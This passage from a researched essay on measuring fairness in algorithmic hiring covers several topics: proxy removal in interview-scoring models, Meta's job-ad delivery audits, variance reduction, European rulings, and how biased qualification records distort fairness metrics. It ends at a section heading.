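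All the models ranked women more accurately than men, and the gap was widest for the visual model, which may help to explain that model's low DI. A model that has learned more about one group tends to spread that group's scores more widely, which affects selection rates when an employer takes only the top scorers. For example, if women's and men's scores have the same average but the women's standard deviation is 25 per cent larger, a cut-off that admits a tenth of all candidates will admit about 12.5 per cent of the women and 7.5 per cent of the men, a DI of 0.60. Booth and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their version of DI does not show which sex was selected less often.

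Such models do not always favour women, either. Booth and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hospitality interviews by Muralidhar and colleagues, whose model was more accurate for men. Muralidhar and colleagues suspected that it relied on forceful speech, for which raters rewarded men and often penalised women.

### What happened when gender became unguessable

To test the second belief, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to guess candidates' gender, deleted the ten features that helped it most, and repeated this until it could no longer guess. For each type of signal, they kept the feature set whose sensitive AUC (sAUC) was closest to 0.5 and trained a new scoring model on it. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, before and after removal.

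| Signal | Accuracy | sAUC | Accuracy for women minus men | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.73 → 0.51 | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.35 → 0.11 | 0.99 → 0.45 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Face and body | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.79 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.52 → 0.80 |
| All three | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.98 → 0.51 | 0.09 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 0.87 |

The removal succeeded for every model by the process measure, but it improved the outcome measure only for the two models that had started below 0.8. The first column of DI values also shows that one measure predicts the other poorly. A speaker's voice revealed their gender almost every time, yet the voice model selected men and women about as equally as the word model did. The visual features revealed less about gender but led to far more unequal selection.

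The visual model's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because practically none of its 250 features survived and it had almost nothing left to rank people with. Choosing 52 of the 524 people at random would give an average DI of about 0.82, since chance seldom splits the places evenly and the formula always divides the lower selection rate by the higher. The stripped visual model's DI of 0.80 was close to that. The word and voice models did not improve because their DI of 0.87 was already at least as high as a random draw would give. A change of 0.02 means little when DI varied by about 0.10 from one repetition to the next.

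The combined model's gain also has a simple explanation, since all but about eight of the roughly 3,770 features it retained were verbal. An employer could have reached the same DI of 0.87 by using only verbal features from the start, with an accuracy of 0.45 instead of 0.38.

Which of these two models is fairer depends on the flavour. Booth and colleagues lean towards the reduced versions, which hide gender and are equally accurate for both sexes. Someone who cares about selection rates and good predictions has no reason to prefer them, since the ordinary word model has the same DI and is more accurate. Its remaining faults are that a classifier can guess a candidate's gender from the words with an sAUC of 0.73, and that it ranks women slightly more accurately than men. Whether those faults justify worse predictions for everybody depends on what employers owe candidates, which can't be determined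 from the table.

Booth and colleagues also tried gender-norming, which rescales each feature separately for men and women so that both have the same average and spread. For the combined model, this raised DI only from 0.76 to 0.81. For words, it made gender easier to predict, raising sAUC from 0.73 to 0.99. This is probably because most candidates never use most of the words on the list, and rescaling turns a count of zero into slightly different numbers for men and women, from which a classifier can infer gender. Gender-norming also resembles the race-norming that Congress banned in 1991. Booth and colleagues advise against it, as do Fabris and colleagues.

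### Why the gains went to the most unequal systems

Other experiments found the same pattern. *Don't Judge Me by My Face* (Hemamou and colleagues, 2021) addresses the common case where developers have no record of candidates' gender or ethnicity, so they cannot train a system to ignore them. It uses the face as a substitute. One part of a neural network learns to predict employability, while a second part learns to match the network's internal summary of the interview to face-recognition software's description of the candidate's face. The first part also learns to make that match fail. Removing information about the face from the summary should also remove some information about gender and ethnicity.

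According to Fabris and colleagues, this reduced sAUC about as much as methods that had the gender and ethnicity labels. DI improved for the very unequal models based on video, but changed little for the more equal ones based on language and sound. In a related study, Hemamou and Coleman removed traces of people's names from text about their careers. This narrowed the fairly large gaps in true positive rates between women and men, but not the smaller gaps between ethnic groups.

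Part of the explanation is statistical. A system with nearly equal selection rates has little room to improve, and small changes are hard to distinguish from noise. Removing features also leaves the model with less information about candidates, which tends to make its predictions worse and its selections closer to a random draw. A random draw treats groups alike, so this shift will look like an improvement only if the model's selections were less equal to begin with.

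The effect of removing proxies also depends on where the gap comes from. As Parasurama and Sedoc argued about CVs, a model becomes biased only if its training data are biased and it can distinguish the groups. Removing proxies therefore helps most when the ratings favour one group, as it did with the synthetic CVs whose scores penalised women. Booth and colleagues matched the ratings of men and women, so information about a speaker's gender added little to their models' predictions, and a voice could reveal gender without affecting selection. Where a gap arises because the groups differ in experience or another feature that raters value, removing proxies will leave most of it in place unless the developer also removes that feature.

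This makes the method a doubtful safeguard in practice. Fabris and colleagues' survey reports that vendors, including HireVue and pymetrics, remove proxies when a model fails the four-fifths test before release. The vendors then confirm the repair on test data, which does not guarantee equal selection rates among later applicants. Research on the subject is also hard to compare because studies use different measures. Yan and colleagues (2020) tried both adversarial training and a rebalanced training set on video data, but the survey lists their fairness measures as mutual information amplification (MIA) and the absolute-error difference. Neither compares selection rates, so the study cannot show whether outcomes became more equal.

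Developers can instead change the training data. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) added copies or synthetic versions of successful minority applicants to the training data. For both questionnaires and interview transcripts, selection rates became slightly more equal and the models slightly less accurate. The data came from one organisation and a limited set of features, and according to the paper, the benefit may be smaller in more accurate models. Zhang et al. (2023) expect machine learning in general to bring incremental improvements in adverse impact but consider it unlikely to solve the problem.

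### After facial analysis

Fabris and colleagues found that visual signals produced the largest disparities across several studies, and they urge particular caution about hiring tools that supposedly infer motivation or personality from images. They argue that even a system that passes one evaluation may fail under different conditions, because there is no solid basis for linking faces to job performance. Several vendors have dropped visual signals, including HireVue, one of the best known, which announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. If the figures from Booth and colleagues are typical, dropping visual signals reduces accuracy very little.

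Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as the face or voice, so it does not cover tools that score only the words of an answer, and it may not cover tools that claim to measure personality. It does not depend on any fairness measure, so a system that read emotions from faces would be illegal even if its selection rates, error rates and sAUC were all perfect.

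American audits have concentrated on selection rates. HireVue (2023), a bias report on the company's scoring tool, follows New York City's rules for automated hiring. The tool sorts applicants into tiers, and at each threshold between tiers the auditors divide one group's selection rate by another's. This is better than a single ratio, since selection rates could be equal at the lower threshold and unequal at the higher one. The rules require comparisons by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability or accent, and they do not require a check of whether the scores are equally accurate for each group.

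Those omissions matter more now that systems score mainly what candidates say. These systems usually depend on speech recognition, so a candidate whose accent confuses the software will be scored on words they didn't say. An auditor could detect this by comparing the software's word error rate across groups, which is an accuracy measure applied to one component. But that check would miss bias in the ratings used to train the scoring model. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that American judges rate interviewees with standard American accents more highly than those with foreign ones. A model trained on such ratings could mark down candidates with foreign accents even when their transcripts are perfect, and it would score well on every measure that treats the ratings as the truth.

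Disabled candidates may lose out for reasons other than their accents or faces. A person with a speech impairment may give shorter answers, and software that checks for eye contact may misjudge someone with impaired sight. These groups are often too small and too varied for a meaningful selection rate, so disputes tend to concern individuals. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at Intuit. The complaint alleged that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a HireVue interview, then later turned her down and advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue rejected the complaint and said that Intuit had not used its AI scoring in the interview. The complaint concerns whether she had a fair chance to follow and answer the questions. That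 is a matter of process fairness in the older sense of the term, which sAUC does not measure.

Newer systems also conduct the interview, and researchers have begun to study how candidates feel about the result. MCML's *How fair does AI seem in job interviews* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI avatar as the interviewer. People whose skin colour differed from the avatar's were more likely to blame a rejection on bias. However, people who matched the avatar in either gender or skin colour, but not both, considered the decision least fair, even less fair than people who differed from it in both did. The study measures perceived fairness, which, unlike the other measures, could change with the avatar's appearance even if every score stayed the same.

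## Job-ad delivery when the eligible audience is unknown

Audits of CVs and video interviews start from a list of candidates. When an employer advertises a job on a social network, nobody outside the platform has such a list, because the platform reports who saw the ad but not who could have seen it. An outside auditor therefore cannot calculate selection rates, which here are the shares of eligible women and men who saw the ad.

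### How a platform picks the audience

The employer chooses a target audience, a budget and an objective. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes two common objectives. If the employer chooses "reach", the platform tries to show the ad to as many people as possible, while for "conversion" it tries to show the ad to people who are likely to respond, for example by applying. Each time a member of the target audience opens the site, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person.

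On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, ads compete on their total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each person.

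Small differences in these predictions can have large effects. Suppose a warehouse job ad has a bid of 5 and a quality score of 0.01, and its predicted click rate is 2 per cent for men and 1 per cent for women. The ad's total value is then 0.11 for a man and 0.06 for a woman, so it beats a rival ad worth 0.08 in every auction for a man and loses to it in every auction for a woman.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann use "skew" for the over- or under-representation of a group among the people who see an ad, and list four possible sources. The employer may choose a lopsided target audience. The platform's predictions may favour one group, for instance because men responded more often to a similar picture. The ad's objective may also cause skew, since groups may differ in how readily they click. Finally, more men than women may be online that day, or other advertisers may bid more for women's attention.

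### Representation among those reached

What an auditor can often see is representation among those reached, Pr(s = g | ŷ = 1), where ŷ = 1 means that a person saw the ad. The hiring survey by Fabris and colleagues lists it as representation in positive predicted (RPP). It is the reverse of a selection rate, because it starts with the people who saw the ad and asks how many were women. Bayes' rule connects the two:

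Pr(ŷ = 1 | s = g) = Pr(s = g | ŷ = 1) × Pr(ŷ = 1) / Pr(s = g).

Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's removes Pr(ŷ = 1), the overall share of eligible people who saw the ad. If women make up a share a of the people reached and a share e of the eligible users, then

women's rate / men's rate = [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − e) / e].

The share of women among the people who saw an ad doesn't show which group was favoured unless the share among eligible users is also known. Suppose 35 per cent of viewers were women. If half of the eligible users were women, an eligible woman was about half as likely as an eligible man to see the ad (a ratio of 0.54). If 35 per cent were women, the two were equally likely (a ratio of 1). If only 20 per cent were, the woman was about twice as likely (a ratio of 2.15).

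An auditor cannot work out e from the employer's targeting settings, because some people in the target audience never open the site during the campaign and others open it ten times a day. To compare only qualified people, the auditor would also have to know which users could do the job.

### Two ads, one audience

Earlier studies ran into this difficulty. In 2015, Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts labelled female saw fewer ads related to high-paying jobs, but they could not tell whether Google's system or competing advertisers' bids caused the difference.

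One way round the problem is to run two ads at the same time for the same target audience, so that the unknown share e affects both equally. Suppose women are 55 per cent of the people who see ad A and 35 per cent of those who see ad B. The table gives the women's selection rate divided by the men's for three assumed values of e.

| Women among eligible users | Ad A | Ad B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
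| 35% | 2.27 | 1.00 | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 0.54 | 2.27 |
| 55% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 2.27 |

The last column never changes, because the factor containing e cancels. If delivery were neutral for both ads, women's share of the audience would be the same for both. The shares differ here, so the platform must have delivered at least one ad unequally, although the comparison does not show which one. The comparison also cannot detect a skew that both ads share. If both ads reached an audience that was 35 per cent women, the auditor would find no gap even if half of the eligible users were women.

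*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, introduced this paired method on Facebook. The researchers targeted a balanced audience, but their ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver reached audiences skewed by gender and race. An ad's content and budget both contributed significantly to the skew. The European non-profit AlgorithmWatch later replicated the findings with users in Europe.

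Budget can affect who sees a job ad because some people cost more to reach. *Algorithmic bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) gives this explanation for a field test in which more men than women saw an ad for careers in science and technology, although the targeting was meant to be gender-neutral. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a system that maximises views for a given budget will buy more views from men. Suppose a view costs 1 cent for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. Spending €50 on each sex buys 5,000 views from men and 3,333 from women, so women account for 40 per cent of views despite equal spending.

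Under an outcome measure, this explanation does not excuse the skew, because the women still missed the ad. In a paired test, two ads with the same budget are subject to the same prices, so skew that comes only from cost largely cancels, along with e. A gap between the ads therefore points to the platform's predictions, but cost could still be making delivery unequal even if there is no gap.

### Pairing jobs with the same requirements

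If a lumberjack ad and a cashier ad reach different proportions of men and women, the platform can say that it was looking for qualified people, provided that more men than women in the audience have forestry experience. American law lets employers prefer applicants with genuine occupational qualifications, and Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their audit with this defence in mind.

Each pair of ads was for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ in gender. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart requires similar skills, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. The software engineering jobs were at Nvidia, where 19 per cent of employees were women, and Netflix, where women held 35 per cent of technical jobs. The sales jobs were at a car dealer and a jeweller's. Women are 17.9 per cent of sales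 staff at American car dealers and 62 per cent in jewellery shops. A platform that selected viewers only by qualifications should show both ads in a pair to about the same share of women. One that had learned from existing workforces would show the Instacart, Netflix and jewellery ads to more women.

Facebook reports the gender of the people who see an ad, but LinkedIn reports only their location, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina to infer gender from location. They uploaded a list with only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so the county where someone saw the ad indicated their gender. They repeated the test with more lists, including some with the counties swapped. The ads had neutral words and pictures and linked to real vacancies. Each ran for up to a day with a budget of $50.

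The table shows how many of the three trials for each pair produced a statistically significant gender gap.

| Pair | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drivers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associates | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad to a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad. The gaps were smaller with the reach objective, which suggests that asking Facebook to find likely applicants makes the skew worse. The gaps did not disappear, so the employer's choice of objective cannot be the whole cause.

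The only statistically significant gap on LinkedIn barely crossed the threshold, and the paper describes its direction inconsistently. With nine tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is more than one in three.

LinkedIn's result is weaker evidence of equal delivery than Facebook's is of skew. In one trial, LinkedIn's county figures identified 241 men and 233 women who saw the Domino's ad, and 194 men and 232 women who saw the Instacart ad. Women made up 49 per cent of the Domino's audience and 54 per cent of the Instacart audience, a difference that is not statistically significant (z = 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96). With samples of this size, a gap has to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be significant, so the trial could easily have missed a real but modest one. LinkedIn also hides counties where two or fewer people saw an ad, which removed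 31 to 44 per cent of the views in this set of trials.

### What the pairing assumes

The audit is conditional in the sense used for selection rates among the equally qualified, but it holds qualifications constant without identifying who is qualified. If two jobs have the same requirements, the same members of the audience are qualified for both, and the unknown share of women among them cancels just as e does. The method therefore needs neither records of y nor the features x. However, it does not give a selection rate for qualified women, and the researchers state that they cannot test equal opportunity directly.

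This comparison depends on the jobs in each pair being alike. The two delivery jobs are convincingly similar. The sales jobs are less clearly so, because a car dealer may reasonably want someone who knows about cars. Software engineers at a chip designer and at a streaming company may also need different specialisms. Even if one of these objections is right, Facebook's defenders still have to explain the results for the other two pairs.

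A stronger defence is that people want different jobs. Perhaps women click on grocery-delivery ads more often because they prefer that work, so showing them pizza-delivery ads would waste the employer's money and their time. The pairing controls for qualifications but not for interest. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann reject predicted engagement as a justification because being less likely to click on an ad does not make someone less able to do the job. A prediction about women in general also disadvantages a woman who would have applied, since she never sees the ad and can't correct the prediction by clicking on it.

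### Meta's variance reduction system

Meta can see who was eligible, so it does not need pairs. In 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups and created a separate portal for job, housing and credit ads, with fewer targeting options. ProPublica and academic researchers tested the portal and still found skewed delivery, which varied with the content of the ad. The platform's own predictions can still favour one group even when employers have fewer targeting options.

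A second settlement, in June 2022, dealt with ad delivery. The Justice Department had accused Meta of discrimination in housing ads. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and built the variance reduction system (VRS), which it later voluntarily extended to job and credit ads. While an ad is running, VRS compares the people who have seen it with the eligible audience. If women are under-represented, VRS can raise the bids for showing the ad to women or lower the bids for showing it to men.

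The comparison uses two shares. A group's delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the number of times the ad appeared on someone's screen. Its eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience received over the previous 30 days. Variance, which here has nothing to do with the statistical term, is

½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

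summed over the groups. If women have an eligible ratio of 50 per cent and a delivery ratio of 35 per cent, variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, so 15 per cent of the impressions would have to move from men to women.

The settlement sets targets for the share of ads whose variance stays within a limit. For example, 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a gender variance of no more than 10 per cent. The corresponding target for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, is 81 per cent. These targets do not cover job ads.

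Like the selection-rate difference, variance can be small when the ratio of selection rates is far from 1. If women's eligible ratio for an ad is 50 per cent and their delivery ratio is 40 per cent, the variance is 10 per cent. If the eligible ratio is taken as women's share of the eligible audience, Bayes' rule gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold. With figures of 15 and 5 per cent, the variance is again 10 per cent but the ratio is 0.30. The limit on variance therefore allows the lowest selection-rate ratios when women are a small share of the eligible audience.

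Counting impressions instead of people can also hide unequal exposure. Suppose a target audience has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the men see twice as many ads because they spend more time on the site. Women's eligible ratio is then one-third. An ad that gives women one-third of its impressions has a variance of zero, though the average woman sees it half as often as the average man. The share of each group that sees the ad at all is closer to what matters, because a job seeker needs to see a vacancy only once. Still, one can defend the impression baseline as a fair reflection of who is available.

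Imana, Shen and colleagues criticise the settlement on similar grounds, pointing to weaknesses in its terms rather than to findings about what Meta does. Meta could lower variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. It could also level down by cutting men's views to match women's, without reaching any more women. An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much towards the targets as one with a million, so Meta could meet them by applying VRS only to small advertisers.

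Running the same ads with and without VRS showed that it reduced variance for housing ads, as the settlement intended, but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. The reduced exposure therefore results from Meta's design and is not inherent to equal delivery.

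The official checks could not have revealed this. Meta proposes and pays the outside reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent. The reviewer recalculates variance from Meta's totals, receives no information on costs and runs no test ads. The Justice Department said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still applies VRS to job ads, which it was never required to do.

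### Rulings in Europe

The campaign group Global Witness brought the issue to European regulators. It placed real job ads on Facebook without targeting any particular kind of user. According to KVIA, the ads ran in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. Global Witness reports that, in one set of results, men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw an ad for mechanics and 75 per cent of those who saw one for a pilot, while women made up 95 per cent of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses and 77 per cent of those who saw one for a psychologist.

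These figures measure representation among the people reached. If the mechanic and nursery ads ran together for the same audience, no single gender split in the eligible audience could make both deliveries neutral. However, the jobs need different training, and more men than women have trained as mechanics. The tests therefore show a large skew but, unlike the Domino's and Instacart pair, do not rule out qualifications as part of the cause.

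The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless held, in an opinion of February 18, 2025, that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated indirectly by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users. Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, explains that the research created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to neutralise it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that Meta acknowledged that gender could be among the algorithm's inputs.

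This approach makes the unknown audience less important, because the complainants did not have to calculate selection rates and the company that held the missing data had to explain the pattern. The presumption did not apply automatically to every attribute. A lawyer for one of the complainants told Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that the tests had also shown differences by age, but the institute found no age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

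France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, calling the delivery system a form of indirect discrimination based on sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). According to NDTV, the watchdog recommended that Meta make job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to describe its measures. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

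### From the ad to the shortlist

An audit of applicants leaves out the people whom the ad never reached, so it can miss a large disparity. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are qualified for a job, and an ad reaches 300 of the women and 700 of the men. Everyone who sees the ad applies. The employer's software then selects 20 per cent of the applicants in each group, or 60 women and 140 men.

| | Women | Men | Women's rate / men's rate |
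|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who see the ad | 300 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 0.43 |
| Applicants whom the screen selects | 60 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 1.00 |
| Whole process | 60 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 | 0.43 |

The disparate impact ratio (DI) of the screen is 1, but a qualified woman had only 43 per cent of a qualified man's chance of reaching the shortlist. The reference population is the applicants for the DI and all qualified people for the 43 per cent. The second figure would be higher if some of the 700 women the ad did not reach heard about the job elsewhere.

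Ratios for successive stages multiply if each is measured among the people who passed the previous stage, so moderate gaps compound. If women's rate is 85 per cent of men's in ad delivery, in screening and at interview, each stage passes the four-fifths test, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.61. Imana, Shen and colleagues cite Dwork and Ilvento's more general result that fair components do not necessarily make a fair system.

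The imbalance is difficult to correct at the screening stage. To give qualified women and men equal chances over the whole process, the screen in the example would have to select 140 of the 300 women, or 47 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of the men. Male applicants could fairly object that they had nothing to do with the ad's delivery. Advertising again where more women will see the vacancy avoids this objection.

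Unequal ad delivery can also distort the audit of the screening stage. Platforms look for people who are likely to respond, so the women they reach may not be typical. Suppose the 300 women include 120 outstanding candidates and the 700 men include 140. A screen that selects 20 per cent of each group could take every outstanding man but only half of the outstanding women, and its DI would still be 1. Fabris and colleagues warn that biased early decisions leave later samples that misrepresent some groups. If the employer trains its next model on this shortlist, 70 per cent of the successful examples will be men.

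Usually no single party holds all the figures in the table. The platform knows who saw the ad, while the employer knows who applied and whom it selected. An employer can compare women's share of the ad's audience, where the platform reports it, with their share of applicants and of the shortlist. A falling share shows where women drop out after the ad appears, but the employer cannot measure the loss before that point unless the platform also discloses who was eligible.

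## Whether records of qualification can be trusted

An employer that knew who saw its ad, who applied and who was shortlisted would still have to decide whom to count as qualified. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and the accuracy measures assume that y, the recorded qualification, is correct, while the disparate impact ratio (DI) and the selection-rate difference do not use y. People who disagree about which kind of measure to use often disagree about whether the records can be trusted.

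### Two assumptions about the records

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish what an employer wants to know from what it can observe. In their hiring example, the employer wants to know how well an applicant understands the job but observes only years of experience in a similar job. Any claim that a decision rule is fair therefore depends on how the observations relate to the quality the employer wants to know.

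Friedler and colleagues prove that their two assumptions support different kinds of rule. If the records are accurate ("what you see is what you get"), treating people with similar records alike also means treating people of similar ability alike. If the groups are equally able ("we're all equal"), giving them similar outcomes avoids discrimination. Neither guarantee holds under the other assumption.

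In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) say that a system amplifies a disparity when its selection rates differ by more than the groups' true qualification rates do. Only equal selection rates avoid this if the groups are equally qualified, whereas equalised odds is enough if the records are accurate, and a perfectly accurate system then passes. In the example pool, the base rates differ by 20 percentage points and the selection rates by 14. The system amplifies nothing if the records are right, but the whole 14 points is amplification if women and men are equally qualified.

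Predictive parity does not prevent amplification under either assumption. A system could select 99 per cent of the men and 1 per cent of the women and still pass if about half of the selected people and 30 per cent of the rejected people in each group were recorded as qualified. Yeom and Tschantz leave open whether some other idea of discrimination would favour predictive parity.

They also consider both assumptions unrealistic and suggest a compromise, which is to assume that a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. Selection rates may then differ by at most α times that gap. With α at 0.5, the limit for the pool is 10 points and the system fails, and it passes only if α is at least 0.7. Setting α too high permits discrimination, and setting it too low reduces accuracy. If the pool's records are right and the employer enforces equal selection rates, average accuracy across the two groups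 cannot exceed 90 per cent.

The employer cannot determine α from the records, which list 120 of the 400 women as qualified. The true number could be 120, if the assessors were right, or 200, if women are qualified as often as men and the assessors missed 80 of them. The records would be the same in both cases. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) proposes correcting biased records by giving some examples more weight in training. But the method assumes that unbiased labels underlie the biased ones, and nobody can observe those labels to check the correction.

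### How a record can mislead

The most obvious problem is that ratings can be biased. Fabris and colleagues describe two main causes of bias in employee evaluations. Stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and black employees. Personal relationships with managers can raise ratings, which disadvantages minority employees if people bond more easily with others like themselves and few managers belong to the minority. Ratings of future promise may also be biased. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Benson and co-authors in which managers wrongly judged women to have less potential.

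Past callbacks are an even weaker record of qualification, because they show only what a recruiter did with a CV. Li and colleagues cite a study of software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV.

A record can also be accurate but describe the wrong thing. Short service, as in the earlier example, may reflect harassment rather than poor work. Even reasonable records of qualification may disagree about whether a tool is fair. Suppose a firm tries out 100 men and 100 women, then checks whom its screening tool would have picked. Supervisors rate 60 of the men and 40 of the women as good, and the tool would have picked 70 per cent of each group. But 50 men and 50 women meet their sales targets, and the tool would have picked 70 per cent of those men and 50 per cent of those women. The tool therefore satisfies equal opportunity when qualification is judged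 by the ratings, but not when it is judged by sales. The sales figures are not necessarily the better record, since a manager may have given men the richer territories.

### Sixty misrecorded women

Suppose the men's records in the example pool are right, but assessors recorded 60 qualified women as unqualified. The system selects these women at the same 10 per cent rate as everyone else recorded as unqualified.

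| Women in the pool | As recorded | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 120 | 180 |
| of whom the system selects | 96 (80%) | 102 (57%) |
| Not qualified | 280 | 220 |
| of whom the system selects | 28 (10%) | 22 (10%) |
| All selected | 124 (31%) | 124 (31%) |

The men's true positive rate (TPR) is 80 per cent, so the measured gap is zero but the true gap is 23 points. An auditor who relied on the records would report that the system satisfies equalised odds. DI is 0.69 in both columns because it does not use the records.

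The size of the true gap depends on how many of the 60 women the system selected, which the auditor cannot tell from the records. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) handles a similar problem in criminal justice, where arrests stand in for offences, by calculating the extreme cases. If the system selected none of the 60, the women's true TPR is 96 out of 180, or 53 per cent. The system selected only 28 women recorded as unqualified, so if all 28 were among the 60, the rate is at most 69 per cent. Women are therefore between 11 and 27 points behind men. If only 20 women had been misrecorded, the women's true TPR could be anywhere from 69 to 83 per cent, and the auditor could not tell which sex was worse off.

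The measured TPR is too high whenever the system is less likely to select qualified people who were recorded as unqualified than those who were recorded correctly. Fogliato and colleagues think this is the more likely case in their field. It is plausible in hiring too, because a model trained on the records learns to favour whatever impressed the assessors.

Small errors can change a conclusion. In the COMPAS data, the tool passed a test of whether its scores meant the same for black and white defendants, but it would have failed if twenty more white defendants in one score band had reoffended without being recorded. In the example pool, if ten women were misrecorded and selected at the same 10 per cent rate, the true gap would be about 5 points.

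### Planting errors on purpose

If the assessors' errors instead fall on qualified women at random, a system that selects 80 per cent of qualified women would select 48 of the 60 misrecorded ones, and equal opportunity would really hold. According to the records, however, it would select 70 of the 280 "unqualified" women, or 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of unqualified men. An auditor who insisted on equalised odds would therefore object to the system, even though it treats equally qualified people equally.

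*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) makes the general point that when labelling errors are more common in one group, even the best possible classifier fails equalised odds on the flawed labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes the opposite problem, in which a classifier meets a fairness constraint on the flawed labels but violates it on the true ones.

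In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) worked out which fairness measures still hold under which kinds of data error. In their model, a firm trains an algorithm on flawed data while enforcing one measure, then applies it to people whose true qualifications are known. The table shows whether each measure still holds for those people.

| Error in the training data | Equal selection rates | Equal TPR | Equal false positive rates |
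|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Holds | Generally fails | Holds |
| Features of qualified people in the disadvantaged group understated | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Equal TPR still holds under the first error because random mistakes remove some qualified people from the data without changing what the rest look like. This requires the mistakes to be equally likely whatever a person's features, which was not true of the 60 women in the table above. Even where the measure holds, the firm sets its cut-offs too high for both groups and rejects qualified people from each. Using no constraint can be worse. In an experiment with American credit scores, the profit-maximising rule excluded black applicants entirely once their recorded repayment rates were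 even moderately too low.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models with no fairness constraint using seven datasets, none of them about hiring decisions. In the training data, they changed the records of some members of the disadvantaged group from positive to negative, then tested the models on unaltered records. The table shows the advantaged group's TPR minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points, for four of their eight comparisons. The last column is the sensitive AUC (sAUC), which measures how well the features reveal group membership.

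| Prediction and groups | No records changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | All changed | sAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Disease in chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0.68 |
| No reoffending, white and black defendants | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |

The errors did the most damage where the features revealed the group almost perfectly. A model that can identify women from the features learns to score women in particular lower. When the groups are hard to tell apart, the model scores everyone lower, so the TPR of white people also fell in the employment data. Removing proxies made the gap grow more slowly, which supports the earlier point that this repair works best against biased ratings.

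Ceccon and colleagues found that the number of people from the disadvantaged group in the training data mattered much less. With 20 per cent of positive records changed, leaving the group out of training produced a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. An employer that adds more women's records to its data without checking the ratings may therefore gain nothing. The experiments probably understate the problem in one respect, because the "unaltered" records may already have been biased.

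### Outcomes known only for people hired
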